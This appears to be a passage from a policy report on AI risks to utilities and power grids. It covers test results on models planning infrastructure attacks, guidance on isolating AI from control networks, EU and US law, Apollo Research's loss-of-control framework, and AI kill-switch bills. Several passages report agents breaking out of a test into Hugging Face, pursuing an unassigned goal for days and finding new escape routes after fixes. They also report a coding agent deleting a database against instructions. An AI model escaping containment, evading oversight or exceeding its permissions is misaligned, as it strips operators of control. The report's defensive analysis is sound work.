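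AI systems are getting better at planning attacks. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about industrial targets such as water treatment systems and asked them to plan an attack. Sabin reports that three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent, and the best foreign model that anyone can download succeeded in 36 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, and it has a commercial interest in the threat. More importantly, it tested whether the models could plan attacks, not whether they could carry them out. However, its researchers used fairly simple tools and think better ones would have raised the scores.

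Actual attacks in 2026 have done limited damage. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that hackers used an AI-written program against equipment in American water systems. They changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Unlike the events in Australia and at Hugging Face, these attacks affected a physical service, but people directed them. Experts told Sabin that the weaknesses already existed and that AI reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs.

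People can also do serious damage without AI. Machine reports that around the beginning of September, saboteurs attacked a substation near Cologne and disconnected generating units with a capacity of 4,200 MW. The wider supply held, whereas the Spanish blackout of 2025 began with the loss of about half as much, so the size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effects. An agent that entered a control system by mistake would most likely cause a local fault, but local faults can sometimes spread.

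### A warning sign or a security failure

Some researchers see the Hugging Face attack as an early sign of loss of control. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), calls it "a major warning shot" and says it may be the last. The agents adopted a goal nobody had given them, organised themselves and pursued it for days. There is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

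The other reading is that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly. It let supposedly isolated agents share a service, gave them the same credentials for it, and left the test running after an alert. The agents got into Hugging Face with the help of login details that people had left exposed on the internet. These problems have well-known remedies. ASD (2026), Australia's signals and cybersecurity agency, recommends isolating agents, logging and monitoring what they do, and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. It also recommends overlapping layers of protection, so that a single failure is not enough to cause a breach. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

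The security reading explains well how the agents got in, but not why they tried. An ordinary program that cannot reach a file reports an error, whereas these agents treated the barrier as part of the problem they had to solve. The events of 5 to 8 July are the best evidence that this difference matters. OpenAI found and blocked the weaknesses, as it would have after any break-in, and the agents found others within about a day of the restart.

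OpenAI could still have shut the agents down at any time, so it had not fully lost control of them. But it failed to direct them, and its one attempt to correct the problem did not last. It did not shut them down because nobody in charge understood what was happening. Activity on the message board dropped off on 12 and 13 July as many of the agents' runs ended, about a week before OpenAI connected the agents with the break-in.

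According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these and have independent researchers trace the worst of them back to how the models were trained. Only the developers can act on the findings. For utilities, which have to deal with the agents that exist, ordinary security measures are the right place to start. If no route leads from the internet to a substation's controls, neither a hacker nor an agent seeking a better test score can reach them that way.

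## Government guidance and law on AI in utilities

Governments also advise utilities to keep internet routes away from control equipment in their own use of AI. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. No utility has to follow the guidance. A binding European Union law covers some of the same systems, but its main duties for infrastructure start only in December 2027.

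### The levels of an industrial network

The agencies use the Purdue model, a standard description of industrial networks from the early 1990s, to show where AI is or might be used. The model sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. Levels 0 to 3 are the operational technology, and levels 4 and 5 are the company's offices. The examples in the third column below are generic.

| Level | What it contains | Example at an electricity company | AI uses the agencies place there |
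| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A voltage sensor, or the motor that opens a breaker | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | A controller in a substation | Small pre-trained models that spot local faults, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screens from which staff run one plant | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
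| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | The archive of past measurements | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, email and planning | Language models and agents for office work, and analysis of exported data |

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This is common practice, not a rule.

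A system's level shows where it runs, not how much it can do. A small model at level 1 may act without anyone's approval, but it affects only one piece of equipment. An AI agent in the billing office could reach every substation the company owns if someone gives it a permanent login to the control network.

Utilities may also acquire AI without looking for it, because some control equipment now comes with AI built in. This equipment may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise utilities to make vendors disclose such features in their contracts, and to ask for equipment that can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud. They also want the operator, not the vendor, to control when AI features are on.

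### The main limits

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reason is that these models can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means physical safety. A language model should not decide whether a boiler has to shut down, but it could draft the maintenance report afterwards.

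The agencies tell utilities to limit, but not rule out, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which is less strict than summaries of their advice may suggest. A complete ban would conflict with their own table, which includes load-balancing models at level 1. Where AI changes how equipment runs, they recommend points at which a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. For example, a controller might adjust a voltage by up to 1 per cent on its own and need approval for anything more.

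Such a threshold works for slow problems, but the final cascade in Spain in 2025 took 24 seconds. If a controller had stopped to ask for approval, the grid would probably have collapsed before it got an answer. In an emergency that fast, the AI has to hand over to simpler automatic equipment.

The agencies say that every process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual work, and that the utility should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and suggest training them to check its output against other sensors or their own senses.

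The agencies also prefer that the control network push data out to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. Some companies enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction.

The agencies list both of Perrow's properties among the risks. They say that adding AI usually makes the whole system more complex, and they warn of an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions". They do not explain how AI tightens coupling, but it could happen when a utility automates a planner's work. Suppose the planner reads a demand forecast each morning and then sets a schedule for the batteries. Connecting the forecasting model directly to the batteries would save the planner's time, but a bad forecast would then take effect within seconds, without the delay that gave someone a chance to notice the error.

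Perrow proposed simplifying systems like this or loosening the coupling between their parts. The agencies give similar advice when they tell utilities to first consider whether an established tool would work as well as AI.

### An assistant that proposes switching actions

Suppose a utility wants a language-model assistant that looks at the state of its grid and proposes which lines to switch. If it followed the agencies' advice, the arrangement might look like this:

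1. The utility checks whether a conventional optimisation program could find the switching actions. If so, it might use the language model only to explain them.
2. The control system sends a copy of its measurements to a server outside the control network. The assistant reads the copy and has no login to the control system.
3. The assistant proposes an action, and conventional software simulates it, as in several of the experiments with grid agents.
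4. An operator compares the proposal with the control room's own screens, then enters the order by hand or rejects it.
5. The utility logs what the assistant received and proposed, under an identity that nobody could mistake for a person's.
6. If the assistant fails or its accuracy drops below a set level, the operators return to their normal procedures, which they have practised without it.

Step 4 would annoy a busy operator, who might reasonably ask for a button that sends the order, but the button would need a path back into the control network. With a connection that only carries data out of that network, the assistant can only give advice. A utility could build a narrow path back that accepts only a few kinds of command, but it would then have to defend that path against attackers and the assistant's own mistakes.

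The arrangement has weak points even without the button. If the copied data arrives late, the assistant will propose actions based on outdated grid conditions. Operators may also trust its proposals too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

False alarms could have the opposite effect. The agencies say that operators need to know how an AI's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. The Patriot's missile reports were unreliable in 2003 because false positives were too common relative to true ones. An assistant that reviews the grid every five minutes makes 8,640 reviews in a 30-day month. If it wrongly called for emergency switching in 1 per cent of them, and a real emergency came once a month, operators would see about 86 false calls for each real one and soon learn to ignore the assistant.

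In the agencies' much milder worked example, a fictional company considers a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk the agencies list there is that staff might replace equipment too early. It would be worse if the model missed the signs of a failure and a generator broke down. The agencies mention missed warnings elsewhere, as a danger of relying too much on AI, so the omission is probably an oversight, but it makes the example a poor one for utilities to copy.

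### Advice without enforcement

Following the document is voluntary. It sets up no inspections or reporting, so it produces no figures on how many utilities comply. The indirect evidence is discouraging, as both Lee and Thapa et al. describe adoption moving faster than monitoring and safety assurance.

Utilities have practical reasons to hesitate to adopt AI, and the agencies acknowledge many of them. AI may require spending on extra hardware, security and documentation. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats. Control room staff may misread an AI system's output or not know how to fix the system. A small water company is unlikely to employ anyone who understands both neural networks and pumps.

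The lack of clear standards may be the most serious objection. The agencies say that current international standards for AI broadly suit office computers, not operational technology. They also say it is unclear whether tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for industrial use. Yet they tell utilities to keep verifying that their AI meets strict performance and safety rules. A careful utility could decide that the cheapest way to comply is to leave AI out of its control systems, which would be sensible for many small ones.

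### American standards and Montana's law

For general risk management, the agencies refer utilities to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It describes how organisations can assign responsibility for AI and identify, measure and act on its risks. The framework is also voluntary. Because it covers every kind of AI, it does not specify how quickly a grid controller must respond or when an operator should disconnect it.

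NERC's reliability standards are binding on the owners and operators of the main American grids, whether or not their software uses AI. The standards require certified operators in major control rooms, restrict electronic access to important control systems, and make utilities track changes to those systems. They already cover part of the allied advice. For instance, a utility could not lawfully give an AI assistant an unprotected connection to a major control centre. But complying with rules about access and changes does not show that a learned model gives good advice. NERC has also published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time grid operations.

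Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 goes further in one respect. When an AI system controls critical infrastructure, wholly or in part, the Act requires whoever deploys it to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or another recognised one. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this duty. The duty is light because it calls for the policy after deployment, when the riskiest decision has already been made, and does not prescribe any particular safeguard, such as a manual fallback.

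The Act mainly protects computing from government restriction. Any state action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A future Montana rule keeping AI out of the controls of private power stations would have to meet this test. A ban limited to equipment that could kill people might well pass, but a general ban on AI in utilities probably would not.

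### Which systems count in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this a narrower test than before.

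In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the guidelines add a condition that the organisation using the AI must have been designated by its government as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and outside this category at a small local supplier.

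The Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples, some of which are hard to tell apart.

| AI system | High-risk in the Commission's view? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
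| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to what the operator knows |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm, though errors could affect grid stability |
| Watches grid networks for cyberattacks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

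A company selling anomaly detection to a control room could plausibly put its product in the second or third row, depending on how it described the product's purpose.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is weak. A wrong warning does not cause an outage, as the Commission points out, but a missing warning can contribute to one, as FirstEnergy's failed alarms did in 2003. The Commission assumes that other safeguards will catch what the AI misses, but they did not make up for the failed alarms in Ohio.

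*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this covers an AI alarm attached to a pump but not an AI controller that the pump needs to run, even though the controller could do more harm. The Act's binding definition should still cover the controller if its failure would endanger anyone, because a recital cannot override the law's articles. However, a supplier could cite the recital to argue that the duties don't apply.

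The switching assistant would be a borderline case. It would look like an optimisation tool if its maker sold it as a way to cut the cost of running the grid, but like a safety component if sold as a way to prevent blackouts. The Commission's examples suggest that an operator's presence often breaks the direct link between an AI's error and the harm. Given automation bias, this probably overestimates how well human approval guards against such errors.

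### What providers and operators must do

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and make the system keep logs automatically. It must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The Act names automation bias as something the people overseeing a system should be aware of. For infrastructure systems, the provider checks its own compliance, because the Act requires an outside assessor only for certain other kinds of system.

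The utility using the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the system seems dangerous, the utility must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. For a large company, fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

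Providers must also report serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A provider might argue that a blackout like Spain's was reversible because power was back in almost 16 hours. A blackout would still count under other parts of the definition if it killed someone or seriously damaged property.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses on the same list. AI built into certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons were similar to the concerns of utilities elsewhere. Technical standards were late, many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and keeping the old date risked significantly higher costs. The legislators had also found the compliance burden "heavier than expected".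 The same law softened a general duty on staff training. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

The infrastructure duties have not started, so there is no compliance record to judge. Systems on the market or in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a supplier that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies in 2030 without meeting the new requirements.

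This suits a relay, whose design may stay the same for decades, but it suits AI less well because suppliers often replace the underlying model. A replacement would probably count as a significant change, so a supplier could save money by leaving an old model in service after better ones were available. The utility might then face fewer surprises from updates but more unfixed known faults.

### Weapons and trading

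The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments left this exclusion in place. A European army could therefore use software like Maven to propose targets without meeting any of the duties that apply to a water company's pressure sensor. The exclusion is unsurprising, since defence is largely a matter for national governments in the EU. But it is limited by the word "exclusively", so a civilian grid company that supplies a military base still has to follow the Act.

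Trading is missing from the Act's high-risk list for a different reason. William Fry lists the eight areas in which stand-alone AI systems can be high-risk, including infrastructure, employment and access to essential services. Finance comes under the last of these, which covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, as Leaseurope notes. The Act's test for adding new uses to the list is based on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Unfairly refusing someone a loan fits this test more easily than a crash caused by a hundred trading programs selling at once, even if the crash costs far more people their savings. Financial rules still apply to these programs, but they mostly make each firm responsible for its own, which would do little about a failure caused by interactions between firms, like the flash crash.

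## Proposals to restrict what AI may be connected to, or to switch it off

The laws and guidance for utilities mostly set conditions for using AI. Some researchers would first ask whether an AI system needs a connection at all, and some legislators want governments to be able to switch AI off in an emergency. One of the most detailed proposals for limiting connections is *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (November 2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

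### Three degrees of losing control

Experts do not agree on what counts as loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes any failure to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent deleting a database after its user told it to change nothing would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

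Stix and colleagues therefore reviewed 130 works to see what researchers describe when they write about the danger. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. Two of the 12 were about infrastructure, and four ended in human extinction.

They derived three degrees of loss of control from these. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American government assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

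They also gave each scenario a score from 0, for damage of $1, to 100, for $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The table applies the formula to two accidents that did not involve AI, without adjusting for inflation.

| Event | Damage | Score | Degree, if AI had caused it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital's loss in 2012 | $460 million | 59 | Deviation |
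| American cost of the 2003 blackout | $4 billion to $10 billion | 65 to 68 | Bounded |
| The least costly of the 12 scenarios | $30 billion | 71 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $550 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Stix and colleagues wanted their scale to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but they used the same dollar figure for both, so the scale cannot identify a minor problem that keeps coming back. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a deviation because its known damage was small, even though the agents found a new way out within about a day of OpenAI blocking the old one. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

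### Context, affordances and permissions

Ideally, regulators would restrict the models that have the abilities and aims to escape control, but Stix and colleagues think nobody can reliably identify them yet. Researchers disagree about which abilities matter, how much of each is dangerous and how they combine. AI companies also set their thresholds differently. One of Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while one of Google DeepMind's depended on how much a model had already sped up AI development.

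Their method relies instead on choices that the people deploying a model make. A utility cannot tell whether a model would ever try to open a breaker it should leave closed, but it can check whether the model has a login to the breaker's controls. The review goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the deployment context, meaning both the environment and the task. It is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Stix and colleagues put infrastructure, the military and AI research itself on their initial list.
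2. Look for ways a failure could spread to other systems, including ones without AI.
3. Remove every affordance the task does not need.
4. For each affordance that remains, grant only the permissions the task needs.
5. Repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

Their example is a model that an army uses either to scan and transliterate old documents or as part of a targeting system. The environment is the same, but only the use in targeting is high-stakes. The affordances and permissions below are illustrative.

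| | Archive work | Targeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affordances it needs | Scanned pages and one folder for the results | Recent images, intelligence databases and a list of proposed targets |
| Affordances to remove | Internet, email and other military networks | Any link to weapons, and any way to edit the databases |
| Permissions | Read the scans and add text, but not alter the originals | Add a proposal with its evidence, but not mark it as approved |
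| Likely result of an error | A historian finds a wrong date | An officer may approve a strike on the wrong building |

The archive is low-stakes only while its results stay in it. If the army later copied the transliterated text into a target database, a misread place name could contribute to a strike, as an outdated entry apparently did at Minab. The second step of the review should catch this risk, but only if someone repeats that step when the army starts using the text in a new way.

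Stix and colleagues also advise considering every action an affordance could enable. An engineer can do this in an afternoon for a controller that can set a valve to one of five positions, but nobody can do it for a model that can run any code it writes. This is a good reason to build narrow connections even where general ones would be cheaper.

Restricting an AI agent's permissions also protects less well than not giving it the means to act, as the Medicare break-in showed. Permissions limit an agent only if separate software or hardware enforces them.

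In a footnote, Stix and colleagues say that people should reject some uses of AI whatever the benefits and safeguards, and give direct control of nuclear weapons as the only example. Ruling out direct control would still let AI interpret satellite warnings or advise a leader, where its mistakes could be just as dangerous. Stix and colleagues do not say which power stations or markets, if any, should also be ruled out, so their method is much less of a ban than its subject might suggest.

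### Will the limits last?

Stix and colleagues expect competition to wear these limits down. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable.
2. Organisations will therefore gain more by giving them wider access, and those that hold back will risk falling behind.
3. Eventually some system will have, or be able to get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability".
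4. Something will go wrong, because the system is misaligned or simply malfunctions.
5. Most paths from there lead to bounded or strict loss of control.

The first step has held up well in the year since they wrote. The second has some support. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* lists competitive pressure among the reasons infrastructure companies adopt AI, and the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits. But limits can also tighten. Regulators added price bands after the flash crash, and America's voluntary grid standards became binding after the 2003 blackout. Both changes, though, followed accidents from which society could recover.

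The third step is an assumption. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which abilities would be enough, or when a system will have them.

The fourth step in Stix and colleagues' argument is nearly certain if any malfunction counts. They give the example of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which explained the word "distribute" when asked about a certain rare string of letters. But an error like that is unlikely to cost $1.4 billion, even in a control room. The argument works only if the malfunction does great harm and is hard to stop. They define the state of vulnerability as one in which a malfunction would be enough to do such harm, so they assume much of what they need to show.

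The last step depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a loss of control is p each year, the chance over n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a century. At 0.01 per cent a year, the total is about 1 per cent. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent but better safeguards halve it every ten years, the total never rises above about 18 per cent, however long people wait. A disaster is therefore close to inevitable only if the yearly risk does not fall enough over time.

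Stix and colleagues give no probabilities and call this part of their work speculative. They argue that society should act as if a loss of control is coming, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. That precaution is sensible when the harm would be irreversible, but it is not evidence that the harm is likely. They also think society might be able to prevent a loss of control indefinitely with testing, monitoring, technical limits and emergency plans.

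### Safeguards before dependence

The Carnegie Endowment's resilience agenda, published on 3 December 2026, accepts AI adoption and asks for early safeguards. In it, Pendleton and colleagues recall their January 2024 warning about dependence on a handful of cloud companies and say that several large outages have since demonstrated the danger. They see AI becoming concentrated in a few companies in the same way.

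They also argue that so much money is going into AI that the industry can bear the cost of making it resilient, but only for a limited time, because operators are building the models ever deeper into their systems. The point about timing is persuasive, but it is less clear that companies will spend the money without a rule that makes their competitors do the same.

Suppose a utility wants AI to control its batteries. If it followed Stix and colleagues, it would first ask whether the AI needs to send commands, or whether a planner could instead load the AI's schedule once a day. If it followed Pendleton and colleagues, it would be more likely to make the connection and design the safeguards along with it. Either approach could lead to a narrow connection with a tested fallback. The results would differ if the safeguards were unproven, because a utility following Stix and colleagues would then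 leave out the connection and give up the savings.

If Stix and colleagues are right that competition erodes limits on connecting AI, only the safeguards inside the system will eventually remain. Carnegie's agenda is therefore worth carrying out even in places that now keep AI away from the controls. Restricting connections is still the better starting point where a failure would be irreversible, because a company short of money can connect the AI first and postpone the safeguards.

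### The American kill-switch bill

A kill switch would be useful under either approach. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order developers to use that ability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence.

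The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Depending on how officials apply the revenue test, the bill might not cover a new model during its first year.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the incidents counted under the bill include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and hiding an ability from monitoring. The bill also counts a "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines as a risky action the developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). It would therefore cover many events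 that Stix and colleagues would class as deviations.

The department could start by limiting a model's speed, computing power or users, and go as far as a full shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company just at the $500 million annual revenue threshold, but it would be much less of a threat to the largest companies.

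The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The Medicare agent also ran on an internal model.

The switch would also be slow, because officials have to consult one another and then rely on the company to act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes this reliance, as well as the concern that future models may learn to bypass a kill switch. An order could have helped against agents that were active for days, but it would be much slower than an exchange's automatic halt, which works within a fraction of a second. A developer also could not shut down copies of a model that other people had downloaded.

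As of late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and will control the chamber.

The American government has already forced one shutdown indirectly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. A narrow order can therefore cut off every customer, though in this case few had probably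 come to depend on such new models.

### The proposals in Britain

In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create a last-resort power to halt a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure. The Labour MP Alex Sobel planned an AI Security Bill to "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

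The British government rejected the kill switch proposal in September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the models elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Parliament can still consider the proposal, but it is unlikely to become law without the government's support. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers a different criticism, that British firms would still rely on foreign technology.

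The Cabinet Office is right about an attack from abroad. Its argument is weaker for a foreign model that helps run a British power station, because disconnecting the model would protect the station even if the model kept running in California.

On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment, meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

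### When switching off causes the outage

The main objection to kill switches is that once a service depends on an AI system, turning the system off can cause the very outage the switch was meant to prevent. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, makes the strongest version of this objection. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the more modest point that businesses could lose a system they rely on without warning unless they have another model ready to take over. The replacement would have to come from a different developer, or the same shutdown order might stop both.

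Switching off an AI model can endanger a power grid within seconds. Suppose one model controls batteries supplying 3 GW to the 30 GW system used earlier to explain frequency, and the batteries stop when the model does. The frequency would start to fall at about 0.6 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz, where relays begin cutting off customers, in 1.6 seconds.

Dependence also makes people slower to use the switch. Suppose a suspect model could do $10 billion of damage. If turning it off costs $100 million, it is worth doing once the chance of that damage exceeds 1 per cent. If the utility has grown so dependent on the model that turning it off costs $2 billion, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. Officials would wait for much stronger evidence while the model kept running. FirstEnergy's staff made a similar choice in 2003 when they decided not to restart a faulty control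 system because they needed the parts that still worked.

### Rehearsal and staged disconnection

A good reply to this objection is to design equipment that keeps running when the AI is stopped. When Google's cooling AI broke a limit, the plant moved to a neutral state and kept running. A battery could likewise hold its last output briefly, then respond to grid frequency according to a fixed rule.

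People cannot take over every job by hand. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that people are too slow to balance loads within milliseconds, so the fallback for that job has to be simpler automatic equipment. For slower, high-consequence work, such as restoring service after an outage, they want a person to approve each action. They also call for systems that people can interrupt and take over in time, and for heavy investment in simulators and exercises. They argue for these measures but do not test how trained operators would perform, and they acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis.

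Disconnecting in stages limits the damage if a fallback fails. The utility in the example could move its batteries to the fixed rule in ten blocks of 300 megawatts, five minutes apart. If the rule failed in one block, the frequency would initially fall by only about 0.06 Hz per second, and ordinary reserves could probably make up the loss. The whole process would take 45 minutes, which is acceptable for a model with a newly discovered flaw but far too slow for one that is already doing harm. If the model is doing harm, operators would have to cut every link at once and risk an outage, so they need to have tested the fallback on all the blocks beforehand.

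Rehearsals have to include real disconnections, because a simulator contains only the dependencies its designers know about. A utility could start with one block on a quiet night and add more as its staff gained experience. This would take staff time and reduce the savings from using the AI. If the utility could not manage without the AI even on a quiet night, it would learn that it had become too dependent while it still had time to change the design.

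Governments would also need to know who depends on a model before they restrict it. Slowing a model down, one of the first steps in the American bill, could be worse for a grid than stopping it, because a controller that receives each answer a minute late would act on old readings. Its fallback should therefore start when answers are late as well as when they stop. A utility that can disconnect the AI at its own site does not have to wait for an official's order or rely on a developer that may have lost control of the model.
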